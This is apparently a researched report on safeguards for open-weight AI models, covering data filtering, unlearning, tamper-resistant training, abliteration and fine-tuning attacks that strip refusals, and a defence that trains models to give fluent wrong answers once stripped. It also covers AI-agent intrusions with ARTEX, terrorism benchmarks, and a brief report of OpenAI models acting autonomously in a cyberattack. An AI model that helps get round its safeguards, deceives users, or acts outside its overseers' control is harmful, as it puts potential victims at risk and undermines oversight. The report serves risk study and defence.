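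The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not weaken the filtered models either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material after pretraining. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, rather than just restore access to knowledge the model already contains.

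Missing knowledge can also come from outside the model. The filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer with each question. Circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right document could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long procedure, where a capable model could combine many documents and help when something goes wrong.

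The team also tried teaching the models false biology, using rewritten versions of real papers. This did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering individual words out of training data may work better than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth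 of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, yet could still learn to refuse medical requests.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many. A larger model may also learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses.

Results outside these experiments are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering reduced knowledge of biological risks in some models but that OpenAI's version was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for removing whole scientific or engineering fields, and much less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Developers also rarely publish how much they filtered, so it is hard to tell why some attempts worked and others did not.

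Filtering a whole field out of the training data also removes knowledge that is useful to legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in high-school and college biology, but they left virology and medical genetics out of that comparison because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. The comparison therefore did not measure what a vaccine researcher would lose. A closed provider could reduce this loss by letting only trusted users connect the model to a library of sensitive papers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who connects it to such a library, although a vaccine laboratory could supply the papers itself.

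### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than virology because it depends on ordinary programming. Moonshot still tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, according to the Kimi launch post.

During that training, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of the announcement, the company traced the improvement to security material in a general collection of training text and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release but kept general programming tasks.

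It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. Constantin gives Moonshot's scores for four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, hacking material included | 90.5% |
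| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

With the hacking material included, the new training raised Kimi K3's score by about 57 points. Leaving the material out reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, or about a sixth. Allowing three attempts per task may hide part of the effect. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would succeed on about 54% of single attempts with the material and 43% without it. Real tasks vary, so these figures are rough, but at either rate the model is very good at writing exploits.

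Most of the skill probably came from learning to program. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, test a guess and fix its mistakes. It needs the same abilities to repair ordinary software. Moonshot could remove lessons about attacks, but removing those abilities would ruin the model as a programming assistant.

The result does not show how much a stricter filter could achieve. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, and the underlying Kimi K3 had probably already been trained on a lot of security material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start of training. Doing the same for a model of Kimi's size would require an expensive new pretraining run and might still leave most of the skill in place.

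Outside testing confirms that the released model is good at cyberattacks. On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network.

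Moonshot aimed to keep an open-weight release from advancing the frontier of hacking, not to make the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The filtering may have helped Moonshot meet that standard. But the standard permits more capable open-weight models as closed models improve, so a developer can meet it while publishing increasingly dangerous ones.

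Removing more of the model's hacking skill would also have hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review, and those people need a model that can find flaws and confirm that they are real. If a developer removed that skill from an open-weight model, penetration testers would lose it along with criminals.

### Removing an ability from a finished model

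Filtering has to happen before or during training. A developer who finds a dangerous ability while testing a finished model can delay or stage the release, but would usually prefer to remove the ability without training a new model. In a process called unlearning, developers adjust the weights until the model performs badly on the unwanted subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) tested several such methods in November for the AI company Reflection. In place of dangerous abilities, the tests used harmless ones, including knowledge of geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with 67 million to 8 billion weights. No method met all three requirements for success, which were to remove the ability, withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration, and leave neighbouring skills intact.

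Some models trained to withhold facts still retained them. Proud and Fram trained two versions of Qwen3 8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. When asked yes-or-no questions about a list of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it looks, because a much smaller model had drawn up the lists, and its most common suggestion was right about as often as the larger models' choices.

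The unlearning experiments gave clearer evidence. In the eight deepest edits, the models became worse at completing statements about geography but still recognised every true answer in the yes-or-no format. A developer who only asked direct questions could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone. All 24 versions of that method also damaged other abilities more than the researchers allowed.

Perl was a test of skill, which made it a closer parallel to hacking. The researchers wanted to make the model bad at Perl without reducing its success rate in Python or Bash, two other programming languages, by 10 percentage points or more. When they edited all 36 layers of Qwen3 8B, the share of Perl problems it solved fell slowly from 94% to 46%, then dropped to 11% within six training steps. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training at the right moment. In a later experiment, three of five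 runs damaged Bash too much before they reached the target for Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the skills the training was supposed to protect, but all five new runs still damaged Bash too much before reaching the target.

Edits to a single layer were easier to control. All five runs reached the Perl target within the damage limits, compared with at most two of five for edits to several layers. However, fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of what each model had lost from those single-layer edits. The developer therefore had to choose between a precise removal that was easy to reverse and a broader one that damaged other skills.

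Rounding also weakened the unlearning. Developers usually publish weights at lower numerical precision than they use in training, which can erase very small changes. In two early experiments, the measured effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the model still in training. A model could therefore look safe in testing but regain some of the removed ability when saved for release, so developers need to test the exact version they plan to publish.

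Proud and Fram also tried four ways of locating the weights or internal features responsible for a fact so they could delete only those. None clearly outperformed less targeted editing. They conclude that unlearning cannot by itself justify releasing a dangerous model. Their experiments do not rule out better results on larger models or real weapons knowledge, but a method that cannot separate knowledge of Perl from knowledge of Bash is unlikely to separate knowledge of attacking software from knowledge of defending it.

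One proposal is to disrupt the links between the steps of a dangerous task, which might do less harm to legitimate users than removing each fact. Another is to collect what the model learns about an unwanted subject in one removable part of the network during training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that directs this learning into a designated set of weights. In its experiments, even unlabelled examples of the subject mostly changed those weights. This is useful because filters miss some unwanted material, but the developer still has to choose the subject before training.

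### Training that anticipates tampering

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and try to make the refusals harder to remove. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues developed a well-known method for this, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) explain in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training. After each simulation, it measures how readily the altered model would give harmful answers, then adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would do less damage.

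Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = average of H(a(θ)) over simulated attacks a + λ × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and a(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack. H is high if the attacked model is more likely to give harmful answers than refusals. R rises when the unattacked model gets worse at predicting harmless text or when its internal activity moves away from what it was before TAR. The number λ sets how much priority the developer gives to preserving ordinary ability.

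Suppose one version of a model scores 0.8 for harm after an attack and 0.1 for lost ability, and another scores 0.3 and 0.4. If λ, the weight on lost ability, is 1, the totals are 0.9 and 0.7, so training favours the second, safer version. If λ is 3, the totals are 1.1 and 1.5, so training favours the first, more useful version. In choosing λ, the developer decides how much ability to give up for resistance to attacks.

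A related method, SEAM, tries to arrange the weights so that fine-tuning that improves harmful answers also makes the model worse at everything else. An attacker would then end up with a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer much use.

Both methods can prepare a model only for the kinds of tampering their designers anticipated, and TAR leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights. In 2026, Kuo and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues using TamperBench, found that several published defences were weaker than reported. These defences can also make a model worse at following harmless instructions. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because it took a lot of computation and was hard to run reliably.

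Proud and Fram's experiments show that protection against one attack may not extend to another. They trained three models to withstand abliteration, and these kept 89% to nearly 100% of their refusals when attacked that way, while three models with ordinary refusal training kept none. But all six lost most of their refusals after eight steps of harmful fine-tuning, the smallest amount tested. The hardened models may have lasted a few steps longer, but the difference is too small for a developer to rely on.

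One response is to simulate stronger attacks during training, as *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes. This raises the cost of training, which the developer has to finish before publishing the weights. Attackers can later use methods that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

### Making a stripped model unreliable

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft has proposed a defence that assumes attackers will remove a model's refusals. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes training a model to behave normally as released but to give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous requests after abliteration. Each wrong answer used in training contains one critical error, such as a false quantity or temperature, but otherwise looks right. An attacker who cannot tell the good answers from the bad ones has little reason to trust any of them.

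The method simulates abliteration during training and rewards the model for false answers only in that state. Russinovich showed that a model can learn this kind of conditional behaviour by training Qwen3 14B to produce a meaningless marker after abliteration. On new requests, the marker appeared in 0.55% of answers before abliteration and 99.98% afterwards. When he trained the model without the simulation, the marker appeared in 78% of answers before abliteration and almost none afterwards.

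He then tested the full defence on eight models from five families, using dangerous chemistry and biology requests. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. An automated grader found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of their answers after abliteration, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in abliterated models without the defence.

Persistent attackers can recover some correct information. With 64 answers per request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests to Qwen3 14B, and for considerably more of the requests to some other models. If an attacker could check every critical detail, the figure for Qwen3 14B rose to about 42%. The method's value therefore depends on how hard it is to check an answer. It would probably suit biology better than hacking, where an attacker can check an exploit by running it.

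The defence also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is already public, so it can protect only a new release. It isn't designed to stop jailbreaks of the unmodified model, or attackers who have reliable information from another source.

Deception also creates risks. A false temperature in a chemical procedure could cause an explosion, and Russinovich accepts that using the defence safely would require closer control over the errors. The defence could also mislead people who remove refusals for legitimate reasons. A safety evaluator who did so to measure a model's safety gap might underestimate what a more careful attacker could get from it.

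### How much effort a safeguard has to withstand

Passing a test shows only that a safeguard can withstand as much effort as the tester put in. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. It used more steps and more distinct examples than any of the earlier studies they compared it with, but even a small company could afford to run it many times. A government or a large criminal group could spend far more. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. A short test would miss this erosion.

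Because altered weights can be shared, the average attacker's resources may matter less than those of the best-equipped person willing to publish the result. A safeguard that is hard to remove still delays attackers, and it fully stops amateurs if nobody publishes a copy with the blocked capability restored. People are less likely to publish a copy that restores a specialised biological skill than one that removes ordinary refusals, because many hobbyists want those refusals gone.

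Combining safeguards makes them even harder to overcome. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to a filtered model, it resisted several kinds of attack better than with either safeguard alone. Developers could make such results easier to compare by reporting how much data, computing time and expertise it took to restore a given share of the missing ability. A government deciding whether a model was safe to release could then compare those requirements with the resources a likely attacker would have.

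## What is known about misuse and added risk

WYSU reports that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026. According to the research centre NCITE, the site now has more abliterated models than models with guardrails removed by other methods.

The supply of stripped models has clearly grown, but these counts are a poor measure of harm. Someone with automated software can strip the guardrails from many models and upload each in several compressed versions, all counted separately. A stripped model too weak to write a working program counts the same as a stripped GLM-5.3. Download counts are also a poor measure, because they include researchers, hobbyists who want fiction, and automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. The figures can also understate the danger, since a criminal group needs only one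 download and can share copies privately.

When people run a model on their own computer, no one else has a record of what they ask it. Private misuse becomes known mainly when police seize the machine, the user boasts, or an investigator finds files the user left exposed, so a shortage of documented cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare.

### Confirmed crimes

The best-documented crimes involving open-weight models are a series of break-ins in the autumn of 2026. The attackers used ARTEX, a free program that a developer published in July, saying it was for authorised penetration tests. It connects to whichever open-weight or closed model the user chooses, and several AI agents then work on different parts of an attack with little human direction.

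Between late September and early October, someone used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike found the attacker's servers and described them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

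CrowdStrike thinks the attacker reached DeepSeek's model through a company that resells access, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026), so the attacker probably did not download it. They may not have needed to remove any guardrails. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most popular among ARTEX users because they were capable, cheap and showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as a penetration test. In the government tests, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 also attempted exploits without being altered.

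A China-linked espionage group also used ARTEX, combining it with DeepSeek and another commercial model, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and probably into a third, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). It also got into an interior ministry in the Middle East. These are one company's findings, and when Bot Mutiny wrote about them in early November, neither CrowdStrike nor the news outlet that covered its report had cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

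Microsoft blames another group, which it considers aligned with the Chinese government, for an attack on customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' computers. The attackers compromised ConnectWise's backup service and, by the FBI's count, gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations or accounts further down the supply chain. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek is about ARTEX users in general and doesn't establish which model the attackers used here.

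Investigators know so much about some of these cases because the attackers were careless. The attacker who targeted the banks left folders of session histories open to the internet, and the espionage group's server intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. A more careful group running a model on its own hardware would have left much less to find. The known cases therefore probably over-represent hosted models and careless attackers.

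Criminals use closed models too. WYSU reports that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose guardrails were on. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI. They involved at least 11 AI tools, and more than 70 people died. Some of the attackers might have done the same without AI, so the deaths can't all be attributed to it. The figures also don't show how many cases involved a model with its guardrails removed.

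### Failed attacks and forum talk

Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that most of the attacks by Microsoft's suspects failed. In several successful attacks, the hackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The espionage group that CrowdStrike followed targeted more than 200 organisations, but CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at only a few. An attacker whose agents work quickly and cheaply can tolerate a high failure rate, so the number of targets overstates the damage, though it does show how many organisations one group can reach.

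Online conversations are weaker evidence, because people exaggerate and rarely prove what they did. WYSU describes two about models without guardrails. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a skyscraper. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls asked how to get around its guardrails, and another recommended software that removes them. Neither conversation shows that an attack or a scam followed.

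Hackers on Russian-language forums also discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some said they only had to claim they were protecting their own company. In June, before ARTEX was available, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still not very good, and that most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. ARTEX supplies some of that skill, which may be why its publication changed attackers' behaviour more visibly than the release of any one model had.

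### Testing models with terrorists' requests

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tries to measure how readily models would help with terrorism. The group had listed 152 ways to misuse AI, and the pilot covered 26 of them and 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each request had three versions, in which the user stated a wish to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The models had one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions or jailbreaks. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers.

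The models fully refused 57% of the requests. They answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. When the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly on the questions they expected. Some of the neglected subjects are harder to police, because a journalist or dissident may also want advice on avoiding detection.

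Two of the open-weight models were versions that other people had published with the guardrails removed. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. If every model supplied an equal share of the answers, leaving out these two would raise the overall refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%. Most of the harmful help in the pilot therefore came from models that still had their guardrails.

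The ranking also did not divide neatly into open and closed models. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, were the safest, and China's MiniMax was close behind. The pilot included only four closed models, too few for a precise comparison, and Falcon3's good result applies only to unaltered copies. But the pilot does not support the idea that closed models reliably refuse such requests.

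The researchers also checked whether the models added to what people could already find online. For each request, they used software to run equivalent web searches, then compared the model's answer with what a competent person could find in a similar time. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models went beyond the public material at least once. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions at least once, including some for making explosives. These figures show that the weakness is widespread, but not how often a given model fails.

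It is unclear whether terrorists would use this help. Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology, and that AI makes them more efficient without transforming what they can do. The director of Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but points out that a model with its guardrails removed, running on a private computer, is also cheap and simple, and is hard to detect. He worries most about people who radicalise on their own. For them, a model that agrees with their grievances and keeps answering their questions could matter more than any single set of instructions. Samuel Hunter of NCITE shares this concern and told NPR that some models without guardrails respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement.

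That argument is plausible but untested. Researchers can benchmark a model's answer about explosives against a web search, but they can't measure months of private encouragement that way. The best evidence would come from the devices of people who planned attacks, and prosecutions make it public only months or years later.

### Sexual images of real people and children

It is much less clear how far open weights contribute to sexual images of real people and children. WYSU reports that people have used popular chatbots, despite their guardrails, to generate deepfake images of child sexual abuse. It also mentions several X account owners who said they had made pornography with abliterated models. That pornography may not have shown children or identifiable people, and much adult pornography is legal.

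People who misuse AI models face fewer obstacles to causing harm with fake nude pictures than with a cyberattack or a bomb. A picture can hurt its subject as soon as someone shares it, while an intruder still has to get past a network's defences. Image generators can also be small enough to run on a home computer, so the need for expensive hardware is not much of a barrier.

A fair comparison between closed and open-weight models would require investigators to identify the tool used to make each image, which may not be possible from the image alone. Arrests would be a biased measure, because the provider of a closed model can report a user to the police, but no company sees what someone generates with an open-weight model on their own computer. Closed models could therefore appear in more prosecutions even if offenders preferred open-weight ones.

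### The marginal risk framework

A crime committed with an open-weight model does not by itself show that the model's release made anything worse, because the criminal might have managed with a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that researchers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A simplified version of the calculation is:

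added harm = (N₁ × p₁ × d₁) − (N₀ × p₀ × d₀)

N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the share that succeed, and d is the average damage per success. Values marked 1 are for the world with the release, and those marked 0 are for the world without it.

Suppose criminals would make 1,000 attempts at one type of attack without the model, and 2% would succeed. With the model, they would make 1,500 attempts, and 3% would succeed. Successful attacks would rise from 20 to 45, so the release would add 25 of the 45. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the damage per attack stays the same. Testing how much the model improves each attempt would reveal only 10 of those 25 added attacks. The other 15 come from the 500 extra attempts, which no laboratory test can predict.

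*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps. Applied to hacking and biology, they show where the data run out:

| Step | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | For example, criminals with little skill who run AI agents against poorly defended companies | For example, a novice who tries to make a known pathogen with a model's guidance |
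| 2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models | High, since skilled teams already break into many organisations and closed models can help them; no reliable count of attempts | Hard to estimate because attacks are so rare; papers, search engines and closed models already offer some help |
| 3. Examine existing defences | Software updates and network monitoring, which vary greatly in quality | Limits on access to materials, and the difficulty of laboratory work |
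| 4. Show what open weights add | Real break-ins with DeepSeek and GLM, but no measure of what those attackers would have done otherwise | Tests of refusals and knowledge, but no trial of current models that compares novices with and without them |
| 5. Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Developers may repair a flaw in days, but users can take months to install the repair | New vaccines and treatments take far longer than a software update |
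| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | How many attackers adopt the tools, and how quickly defenders respond | How far written advice can replace practical skill |

The fourth step is the weakest in both columns. For cyberattacks, the FBI's findings suggest that AI agents increase both the number of attempts and the chance of success, because ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run several complex intrusions at once. But that is the combined effect of ARTEX and a model. ARTEX also works with Claude and GPT, so some of these attackers could have used a closed model if DeepSeek had never published its weights. Stricter filters and the risk of losing their accounts would probably have stopped or slowed some of them, though how many is unknown.

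The attacker who broke into the South Korean banks apparently used DeepSeek as an online service, which the company could have offered without releasing the weights. Releasing them still made a difference if the reseller ran its own copy or if competition among hosts lowered the price. If the reseller passed requests to DeepSeek, the fault lay in the hosted model's weak guardrails, which DeepSeek could have strengthened.

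Some early research on biological risks from open models did not compare them with closed models or web search. Stanford HAI calls one such study, from MIT, a "cautionary tale" for this reason. Tech Against Terrorism's pilot partly fills this gap by including web searches, but it reports biological weapons together with chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. A model may be more helpful than a search engine on explosives but not on viruses. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss compared it with other models in biology, but the results are out of date.

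In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that existing research could not adequately describe the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools.

Such a comparison also goes out of date. Tse and colleagues warn that a test at release cannot show how much harm a model will cause later, since users can fine-tune it and further weaken its safeguards. They want certain changes to trigger a new evaluation. The baseline also changes. Once GLM-5.3 was public, its abilities became part of what attackers already had, so the marginal risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro looked smaller than it would have in July. Every release in a series can pass a marginal risk test even if the series as a whole adds a great deal of risk.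 To measure the total effect, a government should also compare new models with what attackers had on a fixed past date.

### The argument over GLM-5.3

People who work on AI and security disagree about what the evidence so far implies for hacking. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues for wide access because he thinks the important question is who adopts new abilities fastest. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also argues that skilled attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so AI adds less to what they can do.

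Saxe thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, whose providers can watch and block them, when they can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model that is nearly as good and retrain it. He therefore expects restrictions on closed models to mainly hold back defenders. He wants closed companies to offer their models' hacking abilities widely, while monitoring use and responding quickly to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, because he thinks depending on Chinese models that run commands on Western servers is more dangerous than the help attackers would get.

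Three weeks later, an incident at Hugging Face gave his argument some support. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to contain a cyberattack by closed OpenAI models that were acting autonomously.

The autumn's break-ins are partial evidence against Saxe's view. His point about skilled attackers is convincing for the best teams, but the FBI is concerned that ARTEX helps people with little skill. Those people gain far more, and their likely victims include small organisations that cannot use AI to defend themselves. Saxe also observed that AI had not yet caused a crisis, but ARTEX appeared that same month, and most of the evidence came later.

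In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that open weights let attackers find unknown flaws without being observed and run long, convincing frauds with little human supervision. He concludes that defenders should stop concentrating on keeping advanced models from attackers and get better at using them. He believes nobody can stop these abilities from spreading. If so, his conclusion is consistent with his call for wide access. It is a weaker argument for speeding up the spread, which would shorten the defenders' head start.

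In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He considered the model about as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted in April. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked that month. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He wrote that people who feared open weights had in effect predicted unprecedented harm and looked likely to be wrong.

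A wave of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) covers eight incidents from about a week, including PHP2Shell (a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP) and flaws in the code-hosting service GitLab. Someone also accidentally posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers used PHP2Shell against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government.

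There is no public evidence that open-weight models contributed to the flaws themselves. A model could have helped someone find PHP2Shell, helped someone else exploit it, or done neither. Corvin links the attacks to China, but Chinese hackers can use closed models or none at all. The evidence is stronger for the ARTEX break-ins of the same weeks, because the attackers' own files identify DeepSeek and, in the South Korean case, GLM-5.3. People who cite the whole month as proof of what open-weight models can do are combining two sets of events with very different evidence.

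Lambert reconsidered his earlier argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by it, but admits that he is nervous about it and is not a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software, and he gives more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He still thinks some warnings about Mythos were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's statement that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals obtained it.

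Lambert also points out that much has to go right for an attacker. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. The demonstration shows real ability, but finding a flaw does not automatically lead to mass harm, because a criminal with the same page would still have to get people to visit it before Mozilla fixed the flaw.

The South Korean break-ins are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the first version of Lambert's prediction. They were under way or had just ended when he wrote, GLM-5.3 was used in a supporting role, and tens of thousands of people lost control of their personal data. That harm is serious but much less severe than crippled infrastructure, so his broader prediction has held up so far.

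His claim about April is much harder to defend. Anthropic's partners had spent more than four months using Mythos to search for flaws before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and developers will have fixed some of the flaws they found. If the weights had leaked in April, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. The relative calm in September could therefore mean either that the original fears were exaggerated or that the head start worked.

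## Release decisions, hosting platforms and law

Defenders lose any head start when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. Until then, that model's developer can test it, delay its release, limit who gets it or withhold it. After publication, a website can delete its copy and a cloud company can refuse a customer, but neither can control copies on other people's machines. Laws that apply to these companies can't control those copies either.

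### Eleven days for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and further work on the safeguards. Selected security partners would get access first. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. His point is fair, though Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, which makes him a less independent observer.

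Z.ai released the weights of two models on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026) by the Italian IT company noze. The full GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, and GLM-5.3-Flash has 321 billion. At one byte per weight, only Flash fits on eight H100 processors. Flash has an MIT licence. The full model's licence copies MIT's almost word for word but adds a condition for very large hosting companies. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

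Z.ai's eleven-day delay was no longer than the gap Moonshot had planned between launching Kimi K3 in July and publishing its weights, so the delay's value depends on how Z.ai used it. A developer can use that time to strengthen refusal training, let partners scan their own software, or cancel the release if the model proves more dangerous than expected. Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects, some of which may have had no help from Anthropic's Glasswing programme.

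Z.ai's delay was too short for most repairs to reach users. It mainly helped people outside Glasswing, because Glasswing's members had already had Mythos Preview for four and a half months.

It also could not keep Z.ai's outer safeguards in place on downloaded copies. The company told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights that users download. Z.ai said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, but it can enforce this only on its own service. A month after the release, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that GLM-5.3 had come out without meaningful safeguards, because simple techniques usually got past its refusals.

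Outsiders can't tell whether the testing changed anything. Z.ai's model card, the document published with the weights, gives detailed scores for coding and hacking but no results from the safety tests. Z.ai had also announced an approximate release date before it finished testing. It could still have cancelled the release, but the public doesn't know what test result would have led it to do so.

OpenAI was more open about its reasons when it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025. It published an account of its attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible, which let outsiders criticise the decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI still judged its own product by its own rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A careful developer can therefore delay a new danger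 only until a less careful competitor releases a similar model.

### What Hugging Face removes

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports that more than 18 million people share over 3 million models on the site. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it for $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer. Nvidia sells the chips that run those models, so it has a commercial reason to keep that promise and less reason to remove popular uploads.

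Hugging Face's content policy prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas. The company can remove a model or suspend the account that uploaded it. It also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content if AI creates new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, so it doesn't need a new rule to act against models whose guardrails have been removed.

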